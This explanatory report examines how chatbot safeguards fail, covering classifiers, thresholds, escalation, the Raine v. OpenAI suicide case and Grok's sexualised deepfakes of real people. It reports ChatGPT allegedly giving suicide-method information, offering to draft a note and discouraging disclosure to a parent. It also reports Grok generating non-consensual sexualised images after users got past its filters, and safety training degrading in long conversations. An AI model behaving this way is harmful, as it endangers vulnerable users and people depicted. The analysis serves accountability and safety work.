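# How content filters, factual safeguards and human escalation have failed in deployed AI chatbots

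## The safeguards around a public chatbot and the ways each can fail

A public chatbot is a program that answers, in ordinary language, whatever people type or say to it. The best known are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. Airlines, software firms and health companies run narrower ones. All of them use a language model, a system that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Because a language model can produce dangerous or false statements as fluently as good advice, operators add safeguards. Filters block harmful content, other measures try to keep answers factual, and some conversations can be passed to a human.

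How many of these safeguards apply depends on how a user reaches the model. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, a technical brief from McGill University, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) distinguish the model itself from two kinds of product that a vendor builds on it. The developer system, or API, lets other companies' software send messages to the model and has the fewest vendor checks. The consumer system, the app or website that the public uses, can add filters, hidden instructions and age checks. A message typed into a consumer app therefore passes through the most safeguards.

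### Before the user sees an answer

A moderation classifier may read the message first. This is a model separate from the chatbot that scores a message, image or conversation for categories of harmful content, such as violence or self-harm. The system acts when the score passes a threshold. Steel and colleagues found that a classifier on Meta AI blocks harmful requests before the model can respond. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a softer option. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and it stops the reply entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

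Images can also be checked by hash matching, in which software computes a short fingerprint of the uploaded file and compares it with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Hash matching catches only images that somebody has already catalogued, so companies need classifiers to detect new ones.

The model then receives the message together with its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before any conversation starts. According to Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users*, Claude's system prompt includes guidance on sensitive conversations, and Anthropic publishes the text. The model may also be given documents or web pages fetched before it answers, a process called retrieval. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that ChatGPT searches the web when the user asks or when the system decides a search would help; automated systems pick results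 by intent, relevance and recency, and the answer links to its sources.

Retrieval helps guard against hallucination, a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. It doesn't fully prevent it, because the model still writes the answer in its own words and can misread a page or go beyond it. Some operators could add a grounding check, an automatic test of whether the retrieved text supports an answer. This check compares the answer only with the retrieved text, so it won't catch an error in the text itself. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT search mentions links but no grounding check, which leaves at least some of the checking to the reader.

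Another safeguard is safety training, which teaches the chatbot itself to refuse, redirect or respond carefully. OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. It also describes a later method, "safe completions", which teaches the model to give a partial or high-level answer where full detail could be unsafe. This training affects only the chatbot's reply, so nobody at the company learns of the conversation unless another part of the system is monitoring it.

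An output classifier, a moderation classifier that checks the chatbot's answers, can then block replies that safety training failed to prevent. OpenAI applies stricter blocking to minors and logged-out users.

If the conversation suggests a risk of suicide, the user should also see a crisis message, which companies build in different ways. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to name a hotline (988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom) and describes this logic as "built into model behavior". On Claude.ai, a separate classifier triggers a banner with helplines supplied by ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a "one-touch" hotline panel in Gemini that stays available for the rest of the conversation. Trained behaviour can weaken as a conversation grows longer. A panel avoids this problem once it has appeared, but it appears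 only if a detector flags the conversation.

### After the answer

The remaining steps generally run after the user has read the reply. Escalation means moving a case from the chatbot to a person or service able to act on it. The most complete form is a handoff, in which a human takes over the conversation, as when a shop's support bot passes a customer to an agent. A hotline banner is less complete because the user still has to make the call. In August 2025 OpenAI was only considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT.

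In human review, company staff or contractors read flagged conversations, without joining them, and may ban users, send notifications or refer cases. Reviewers can miss whatever the flagging software misses. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that the company's expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". User reports can bring other conversations to reviewers, but only if the person in the chat complains or someone else notices a problem.

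Some harms are visible only across many interactions. To find them, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, particularly for computer-use and cyber misuse.

At the end of the chain, a company may notify a parent or report the user to the authorities. A law enforcement referral is a company's own decision to report a user to the police, as distinct from its response to a police request. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists several kinds of request for January to June 2026, including 146 government requests for the content of user data and 28 emergency requests. CSAM reports are also separate from referrals. They go to a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and are far more numerous, with OpenAI sending 126,597 in the same six months.

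### What moving a threshold does

Any safeguard that sorts cases can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The safeguard flags it | The safeguard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful case** (a user plans an attack) | True positive | False negative |
| **Harmless case** (a novelist writes about one) | False positive | True negative |

A false negative is a harmful case that the safeguard lets through, and a false positive is a harmless case that it flags. False negatives lower recall, which is the share of harmful cases that the safeguard flags. False positives lower precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful.

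In an invented example, a classifier scores 100 conversations from 0 to 1, and 10 of them are harmful. With the threshold at 0.8, it flags 6 conversations, 5 of them harmful, so recall is 5 out of 10 (50%) and precision is 5 out of 6 (83%). The operator lowers the threshold to 0.5 to catch the harmful conversations it missed. The classifier now flags 24 conversations, 9 of them harmful. Recall rises to 90%, but precision falls to about 38%, and the number of harmless conversations flagged rises from 1 to 15.

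This trade-off exists because harmful and harmless messages can get similar scores. A murder scene in a thriller and a real plan can use much the same words, so wherever the operator sets the threshold, the filter will flag some harmless messages and miss some harmful ones. The share of false flags also depends on the base rate, which is how common the harmful case is among all users or conversations. The rarer the harm, the larger the share of flags that are false, and a base rate of one in ten is almost certainly far higher than that of a real chatbot.

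A better classifier can reduce false flags without missing more abusive images. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new CSAM image classifier. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that, on user-uploaded images, the classifier produces 48% fewer flags than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images. If the number of true positives stays constant while flags fall to 52% of their former number, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

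Recall is harder to establish, because matching the old tool's count doesn't show how many images both tools miss. SafetyKit, an early partner, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is a recall figure for one kind of image. At fal, another early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is closer to a measure of precision. The two figures come from different material, so they cannot be combined into one score for the tool.

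Models with safety training also make both kinds of error. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, on single synthetic messages about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clearly risky requests and refused 0.075% of the benign ones. These are good results, but they cover only messages with no earlier conversation.

How high to set a threshold depends on what happens to the people it flags. According to Anthropic's self-harm protocol, the company's crisis banner appears even for fiction about suicide and for users asking how to help someone else. A low threshold makes sense there because a needless banner does the user very little harm, but it would be harder to justify if a flag could lead to a visit from the police.

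### OpenAI's account of its own process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), which is mostly about violence, gives the fullest public description of the later steps. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists (lists of forbidden items) and other automated monitoring first examine what users write and how they behave. When these tools flag an account or conversation, trained staff review it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. OpenAI says it involves people because automated systems can pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

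The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation, or send it on for closer review. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also disable the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The user can appeal.

OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, those with signs of serious real-world harm, and rates the risk against structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This is also a threshold, although people apply it instead of software, and it involves the same trade-off. OpenAI says its criteria are flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. Flexible criteria should catch more real plans, but also lead to more reports about people who would have done nothing.

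OpenAI handles distress separately. If its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, the company may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. In April, it had not yet released a similar feature planned for adults, which would notify a contact chosen by the user.

According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI also disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026.

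This is the company's description of its own procedure, and it contains no error rates. The April post doesn't say how many conversations the software flags, how many people read them, how long a case waits or what the structured criteria are. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized the lack of detail at the time. The October figure is less useful than it could be because OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison and no count of arrests or charges, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

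OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. Authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies guilt and argues that OpenAI passed on the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. A single disputed case cannot show how often referrals are right.

Anthropic has published less about these later steps, and Google appears to have as well. Anthropic describes its classifiers, warnings and account terminations, but neither its 2025 account of its safeguards nor its self-harm protocol gives a standard for calling the police. The protocol also doesn't say that anyone reads the chats that trigger a banner. Anthropic does refer users to the police, however. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, covers a Florida woman who faces a felony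 charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, and the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals within six weeks. Anthropic is fairly open about other matters. It publishes test results for its models and, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), counts of banned accounts and appeals.

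Google's account of Gemini focuses on what the user sees. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports what Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, a bioethicist at Santa Clara University, asked about it: who makes the decision when a crisis comes up, and how?

The law may explain part of this unevenness. California requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services, and to publish its details, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). This requirement covers the crisis message, but the law scholar Geist (2026) wants companies to also disclose the standards they use when they go beyond flagging or banning, and how many reports they make to the police each year.

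### Four kinds of failure

When a chatbot does harm despite its safeguards, the cause is sometimes a filter that was too weak. Other parts of the safeguards can also fail, and a stricter filter does not fix those failures.

The safeguard may not detect the problem. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content that its systems should have blocked, usually because the classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. The company was tuning its thresholds in response. Tuning helps with content that scored just below the threshold, but not with content that the classifier scored as harmless, which requires a better classifier.

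A safeguard can detect a problem and still fail because the detection triggers no action. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review for users planning to harm others. For users at risk of harming themselves, it described trained replies, blocked outputs and hotline numbers, but no human review. Under such an arrangement, a classifier can correctly flag message after message from a suicidal user without any person finding out, and lowering its threshold would only add more flags that nobody reads.

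Even when detection works, the system or the reviewer can take the wrong action. A hotline number does little about a threat to somebody else. Banning a dangerous user removes them from the product, but it also stops the company from seeing what they do next and does not warn the potential victim. The company can also overreact, for example by reporting someone to the police for writing fiction. The classifier's precision and recall don't measure these errors, because the flag was correct.

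Finally, a safeguard may exist but be missing from the version in use. According to Anthropic's protocol, its automated self-harm detection runs in its consumer application. A business that builds a chatbot on Claude through the API has to arrange its own protections, and Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lists safety filters among the options developers can enable. The model may also differ between versions. Steel and colleagues compared ChatGPT's app with its API, but the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, so they could not tell how much of the difference in safety came from the app's added guardrails.

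## Adam Raine and ChatGPT: flagged messages that led to no intervention

Adam Raine was a high school student in California who started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging product defects, negligence and wrongful death. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), written by their lawyers, Jay Edelson and colleagues, gives unusually detailed figures for what a moderation classifier detected in Adam's messages. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

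### What the parents allege

According to the complaint, Adam began writing to ChatGPT about his feelings in late autumn 2024. In December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him when his anxiety was bad, though he never acted on intrusive thoughts. ChatGPT replied sympathetically that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts. By 10 March 2025 he was asking whether he counted as suicidal, and ChatGPT replied that part of what he described sounded like "active suicidal ideation". He then told it about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and sent photographs of injuries from two of them.

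Some of ChatGPT's replies suggested that Adam seek medical care or reach out for help. In others, his parents allege, it gave him information about suicide methods, sometimes right after listing crisis resources, and offered to help him write a suicide note. When he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her about this kind of pain.

While this went on, the lawyers write, OpenAI's moderation system was scoring every message and image. They count 377 messages that it flagged for self-harm, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The counts divide up like this:

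| Score for self-harm | Messages | Share of flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% |
| Above 50%, up to 90% | 158 | 42% |
| 50% or lower | 196 | 52% |

Since about half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, the threshold for a flag must have been below 50%. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. A few hours before his death, Adam uploaded a photograph of the preparations he had made. The lawyers write that it scored 0% for self-harm.

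They allege that none of the flags led OpenAI's systems to end a conversation, notify his parents or require a move to human help.

The lawyers present the scores as a record that OpenAI's systems made while Adam was writing. They don't explain how they got the scores, and they filed the complaint before discovery, when OpenAI would have to hand over internal records. They also attribute the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can use to score text and images. They may therefore have run Adam's saved chats through this tool after his death. If so, the figures would still show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what ChatGPT's own monitoring recorded at the time.

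### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company called the death "a tragedy" and argued that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI's lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also cited his messages telling ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

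MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's filing, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that he had also looked for information on suicide from other sources. OpenAI also argued that it was not liable because he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

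The complaint partly supports OpenAI's account of Adam's history, because it quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This matters a great deal in determining what caused his death, but much less in judging whether the safeguards worked, because suicide safeguards are meant for people already at risk. Similarly, OpenAI's argument about its terms of use may reduce its liability, but a rule in those terms does very little to protect a teenager in crisis.

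The two sides' counts can both be true. The parents' lawyers accept that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, and OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is smaller than the 377 flags. If the number of referrals is close to 100, and each followed a different flagged message, nearly three quarters of the flagged messages got no referral. But some referrals may have followed messages that the classifier never flagged, and only the full chat history could show how many did. The two sides disagree more fundamentally about whether repeating a referral is enough when the person keeps coming back and reporting new attempts.

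### The coordinated cases in California

By mid-November 2025, plaintiffs in seven other cases had sued OpenAI in California over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and they asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 cases into one proceeding and paused all of them until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, neither side could bring motions over documents or continue to contest whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

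Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the proceeding, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, with four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI separately. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares their suits with the states' earlier claims against Meta.

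A central question in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and its stricter standards. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices are product defects. Courts have taken different approaches to similar disputes about social media. National Law Review contrasts two decisions from 2023. In one, a California state court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". In the other, a federal court in California considered each disputed function of the platforms separately. If Schulman takes the second approach, he could consider whether the lack of an automatic stop is a design defect without classifying ChatGPT as a whole.

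### Scoring messages one at a time

Whatever the courts decide, the alleged flags help explain how a system can flag many messages and still miss the danger. One reason is that a moderation classifier can work at two levels. Message-level scoring rates each message without regard to what came before. Conversation-level scoring assesses the combined risk across a whole exchange, or across one person's exchanges over weeks.

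The parents' lawyers write that OpenAI's technology could do both, and that conversation-level analysis "would have revealed textbook warning signs". This wording suggests that, as far as the lawyers know, OpenAI didn't apply such analysis to Adam's chats while he was alive.

Some of Raine's messages show why context could matter. After one suicide attempt, he sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether anyone would notice it. The question doesn't mention suicide, and on its own it could come from someone who had fallen off a bike. It is alarming only when read with the previous message, in which he reported the attempt.

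A system that scores each message separately can also miss a user who sends many moderately worrying messages. Suppose it acts only on messages that score above 0.8, and a user sends 20 messages in a week that each score 0.4. If a score of 0.4 means a 40% chance that a message is about self-harm, about 8 of the 20 are, but the system acts on none of them. A second rule that adds up each user's scores over a week and acts when the total passes 5 would catch this user, whose scores total 8. The operator would still need the first rule to catch a single message that scores 0.95.

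It also matters whether a system counts flagged messages or tracks their percentage. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, which the Raines filed in October 2025, alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. If a "chat" here means one message from Adam, he was sending about 2,100 a week by April, and 20 flags a week would be about 1% of them. The percentage was probably similar in the winter, when he was sending far fewer messages and getting far fewer flags. A monitor that tracked the percentage of flagged messages might therefore have shown almost no change, while one that counted flags per person would have shown a large increase.

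Conversation-level scoring has drawbacks. A novelist who spends months on a book about suicide will also build up a high score, and so will a volunteer who uses ChatGPT to prepare for helpline shifts. The operator also has to keep and analyse people's most private conversations over a long period, which some users would reasonably object to.

### What a score of 90% means

A 90% score means a 90% chance that the user is in danger only under two assumptions. The first is that the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the messages it scores at 90% really belong to the category, and likewise for other scores. If OpenAI's classifier were well calibrated on Adam's messages, at least about 100 of the 181 messages that scored above 50% would really have been about self-harm (nine tenths of the 23 that scored above 90%, plus half of the other 158).

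The second assumption is that the category measures danger, but a classifier can detect with high confidence that a message is about self-harm without measuring the writer's risk. A student's essay on suicide prevention could score higher than a vague goodbye from someone who has made a plan. To rank users by danger, the classifier needs to estimate severity as well as topic.

On the day the Raines filed their suit, OpenAI admitted that its classifier had underestimated severity, in a post that names no individual case. It chose to tune the thresholds, which can work if the error is consistent. If severe content that should score 0.9 regularly scores 0.6, the operator can set the threshold at 0.6 and accept more false positives.

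Lowering the flagging threshold wouldn't have helped with Adam's last photograph, which scored 0%, because a threshold low enough to catch it would flag every image on the system. A classifier that scored the image together with the conversation around it might have done better, since the lawyers point out that Adam had been writing about suicide for months by then.

The complaint also cites OpenAI documentation as claiming that the Moderation API detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". If accuracy means the share of all messages that the tool sorts correctly, it is a poor measure for a rare harm. When one message in 1,000 is about self-harm, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the self-harm messages. Recall for severe cases, meaning the share of them that the tool flags, would be much more useful, along with a calibration test on long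 conversations with teenagers.

### A flag with no action attached

Even a perfectly accurate score has no effect unless the system acts on it. In August 2025, OpenAI could automatically block unsafe replies, but the human review it described covered only threats to others. OpenAI also did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

The hotline referrals came from ChatGPT's training and worked separately from the flagging. The chatbot could recommend a crisis line when no classifier had flagged a message, and a flag did not guarantee that it would. The 377 flags and the 100 or more referrals may therefore have come from two largely independent systems.

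Adam's age may be another example. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details from a user's conversations, had recorded that he was 16. OpenAI's post mentions added protections for users it knows to be under 18. But the moderation system can use an age stored in memory only if it reads that memory, and the complaint doesn't establish whether OpenAI treated his account as a minor's.

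The parents argue that OpenAI could easily have done more, because ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. This shows that an automatic refusal was technically possible, but it is weaker evidence that ending the conversation would have been right. A user who is wrongly refused song lyrics loses very little, whereas cutting off a suicidal person at four in the morning could leave them with nobody to talk to.

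OpenAI's instructions to the model seem to reflect this worry, although the parents see a commercial motive. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT originally refused outright to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI told it instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers allege that in February 2025 OpenAI also took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". They link this second change to the steep rise in Adam's use of ChatGPT, but his condition was getting worse over the same weeks, so the timing alone can't show that the change caused the rise.

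Keeping a distressed person talking can be reasonable, but a user who has a chatbot to talk to may feel less need to look for help elsewhere. When a chatbot is instructed to continue the conversation, it is therefore more important that something else can bring in help. Adam's parents allege that he came to rely on ChatGPT in this way, and he told it that it was the only one who knew about his attempts. OpenAI could have brought in a human reviewer or messaged a parent without ending the conversation. Either step would also have meant more false alarms and less privacy, and alerting a parent can make things worse for a teenager who is afraid of that parent.

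### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI also admitted in the post that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT refers a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent but, after many messages over a long period, eventually gives an answer that goes against the safeguards.

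The post doesn't explain why this happens. A likely reason is that the model bases each new reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. At the start, there is little text to pull the reply away from the behavior learned in safety training. After several hundred messages, most of the model's input is the conversation itself, with its established tone and earlier answers, and language models tend to continue the patterns in the text they are given.

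Long conversations would be a problem even if safety training never weakened, because each reply is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that each reply is safe with probability 0.999, and that errors are independent, which means that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that every reply in a conversation is safe is then 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each reply:

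| Replies | Chance that all are safe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

A chatbot that gets one reply in 1,000 wrong would thus produce at least one unsafe reply in 63% of conversations with 1,000 replies. The Raine complaint alleges that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. If half of them were ChatGPT's, he was getting 1,000 replies about every three days.

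Real errors are not independent, however. An unsafe reply stays in the conversation and becomes part of the input for later replies, so the model may continue in the same way. Users also tend to return to the same subject in the same words, so a model that misjudges a phrase once will probably misjudge it again. Some subjects are also harder for the model, so someone in a suicidal crisis faces a much higher risk of an unsafe reply to each message than someone asking about geometry, who could probably send 1,000 messages without getting one.

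This clustering changes who gets hurt. Suppose 1,000 users each receive 1,000 replies, and 1,000 of those million replies are unsafe. If the errors were independent, about 630 users would see at least one, and most of them would see only one or two. If all the errors fell on 10 users instead, those 10 would get 100 unsafe replies each and the other 990 would get none. Both cases average 99.9% safe, so a company that looked only at the average could not tell them apart.

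If safety also declines over time, the chance that every reply is safe is lower than the table suggests. If each of the first 500 replies has a 0.999 probability of being safe and each of the next 500 has a 0.99 probability, the chance that all 1,000 are safe is about 0.4%, compared with 37% if the probability stays at 0.999.

### Tests with more than one message

The usual way to test a model's safety is to send it a single harmful request and grade the answer. Anthropic's single-message test of Claude Opus 4.5 worked this way. The Raines' lawyers argue that such tests made GPT-4o, the model Adam used, look much safer than it was.

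The Raine family's lawyers take their evidence from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published with the model in August 2025. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in a test with one prompt and one answer, but 73.5% in a newer test with several exchanges in the same conversation. The lawyers describe the newer test as closer to how people use ChatGPT.

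The drop of more than a quarter doesn't show how much of the problem is degradation, because the newer test may have used harder questions as well as longer conversations. Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If a test fails a conversation whenever any reply in it is unsafe, a model that is safe in 97% of replies would pass only about 74% of ten-reply conversations, even if its replies became no riskier as the conversation went on. To measure degradation separately, a tester would have to ask the model the same question at different points in a conversation and compare the answers. Adam's exchanges ran to thousands of messages over several months, far more than ten replies.

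### What OpenAI has changed

By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. This figure is relative, so it could describe a fall from 20% of responses to 15% or from 2% to 1.5%. OpenAI also didn't break it down by conversation length. The company was working to make safeguards last through long conversations and carry over between chats, so that the model could take account of suicidal intent expressed in an earlier chat.

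In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let it alert the parents of a teenager in distress. For linked accounts, this addresses the lack of intervention more directly than a better classifier would. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. These tests should better match the failure OpenAI had admitted to six months earlier, but the post gives no results from them.

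One of the newer lawsuits concerns conversations that took place after these changes. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed it in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. As Focal News describes the suit, Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March, and the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. In its February post, OpenAI responded to such cases generally by saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances and that people should reserve judgment until the facts come out in court. The published accounts of the Habib case don't mention whether a classifier flagged any of his messages, so it's unclear whether detection failed or whether, as the Raines allege in Adam's case, the system detected the danger but no intervention followed.

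## Grok's sexualised images of real people: a filter with gaps in its coverage

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available inside X, the social network he also controls. Around New Year 2026, about six months after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, users got it to turn ordinary photographs of real people, mostly women and children, into sexualised pictures. xAI had filters, but what they blocked depended on the version of Grok, the date and, later, the country. Adam Raine's parents allege a different failure, in which a classifier detected danger and nothing followed.

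### Three versions of one chatbot

The most detailed account of the episode is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It distinguishes three ways to reach Grok. "Grok on X" is a chatbot that X Corp. provides inside the social network. @Grok is an X account that xAI runs, and it replies when a user addresses it in a thread. Standalone Grok is xAI's own app and website. Pictures that @Grok makes in a public thread are public by default, while others can see pictures from the other two versions only if the user shares them.

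These versions gained image tools in stages. @Grok began generating pictures in March 2025 and editing existing ones about a month later. In July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including pictures other people had posted.

According to the companies, "adversarial users" began within days to use innocuously worded requests to get @Grok to produce sexualised images of identifiable people, including children. On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, giving their estimated ages as 12 to 16. X Corp. says it started its crisis protocol that day.

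How much the new button contributed is unclear. It sent users to the standalone website, but the commissioner found that the concerns arose mainly from @Grok. The button may have contributed mostly by making people aware that they could edit a stranger's photograph.

### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images) between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 images of children. Press reports gave 1.8 million for roughly the same period, and a rate of over 6,000 an hour. Three million images over 11 days is about 11,400 an hour, so the estimates differ by less than a factor of two. Nobody could have inspected that many images individually in that time, so the Center's figure must depend on a sample, an automatic classifier or both, and on how it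 defined "sexualised".

AI Forensics, another non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes the sample as 50,000 posts on X that mentioned Grok. Over half of the images contained people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. Neither figure measures how many images were illegal, because minimal clothing presumably includes swimwear and the 2% covers every image of someone who looked that young, sexualised or not.

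A study of public posts also misses images people made privately. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful images from Standalone Grok. X Corp. had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada, but that count is very narrow because it depends on somebody seeing a picture, recognising what it is and complaining. The commissioner took no position on the total number of images.

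### Restrictions, version by version

xAI introduced its main restrictions in this order:

| Date | @Grok | Grok on X | Standalone Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | Block on sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people; image generation only for paying X users | Block not yet in place | Block not yet in place |
| 14 January 2026 | Block continues | Same block | Same block |
| By June 2026 | | | No image or video generation for free users in the Imagine tab; a limited amount in the Chat tab |

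Applying the new block to @Grok first made some sense, since its pictures went straight into public threads. But for six days the block did not cover the standalone website, which the "Edit Image" button opened. Unless xAI had also changed the button, a user looking at somebody's photograph on X could still reach an unblocked version with one click.

The subscription rule reduces the number of people who can request images but, unlike a filter, doesn't assess the images themselves. xAI introduced it on the same day as the block, so their effects are hard to separate. By 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in close to 10% of the images it sampled, down from over half. X Corp. reported a smaller improvement, a fall of about half in "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but the commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had been halved.

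The filter also had a geographic gap. X said in mid-January that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Under such a rule, whether a woman in London is protected could depend on the law where the person editing her photograph is, even though the image can reach her colleagues from anywhere.

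Problems continued after these changes. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. This may partly be a failure to remove old images, which blocking new requests doesn't delete. But Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people when users explicitly said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

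### Why a better score would not have been enough

A more accurate classifier could correct the kind of severity errors that OpenAI admitted to, but it cannot detect consent when neither the photograph nor the request indicates it. Suppose two people upload similar beach photographs of adults and ask for the same sexualised edit. One is a model working on her own portfolio, and the other is using a photograph of a former partner who has not consented. The classifier has no basis for scoring the two requests differently, so no threshold will separate them.

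An operator can refuse such edits for every identifiable person, or get evidence of consent elsewhere, for instance by checking that the user is the person in the photograph. The commissioner accepted that verifying consent might be impractical on a general social network or a free chatbot, but thought this made strong filters more necessary, because nothing else protected the person in the picture.

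With children, consent is irrelevant and the filter needs to recognise age. xAI's safeguards included hash matching and classifiers that looked for keywords such as "child". Hash matching does not help with a picture that Grok has just created. The keyword check examines the request, but the photograph may be the only evidence of the person's age.

These limits don't explain the Reuters finding, because the users had stated that the people pictured did not consent. Either Grok's filters didn't use that information, or xAI's rules allowed the images anyway.

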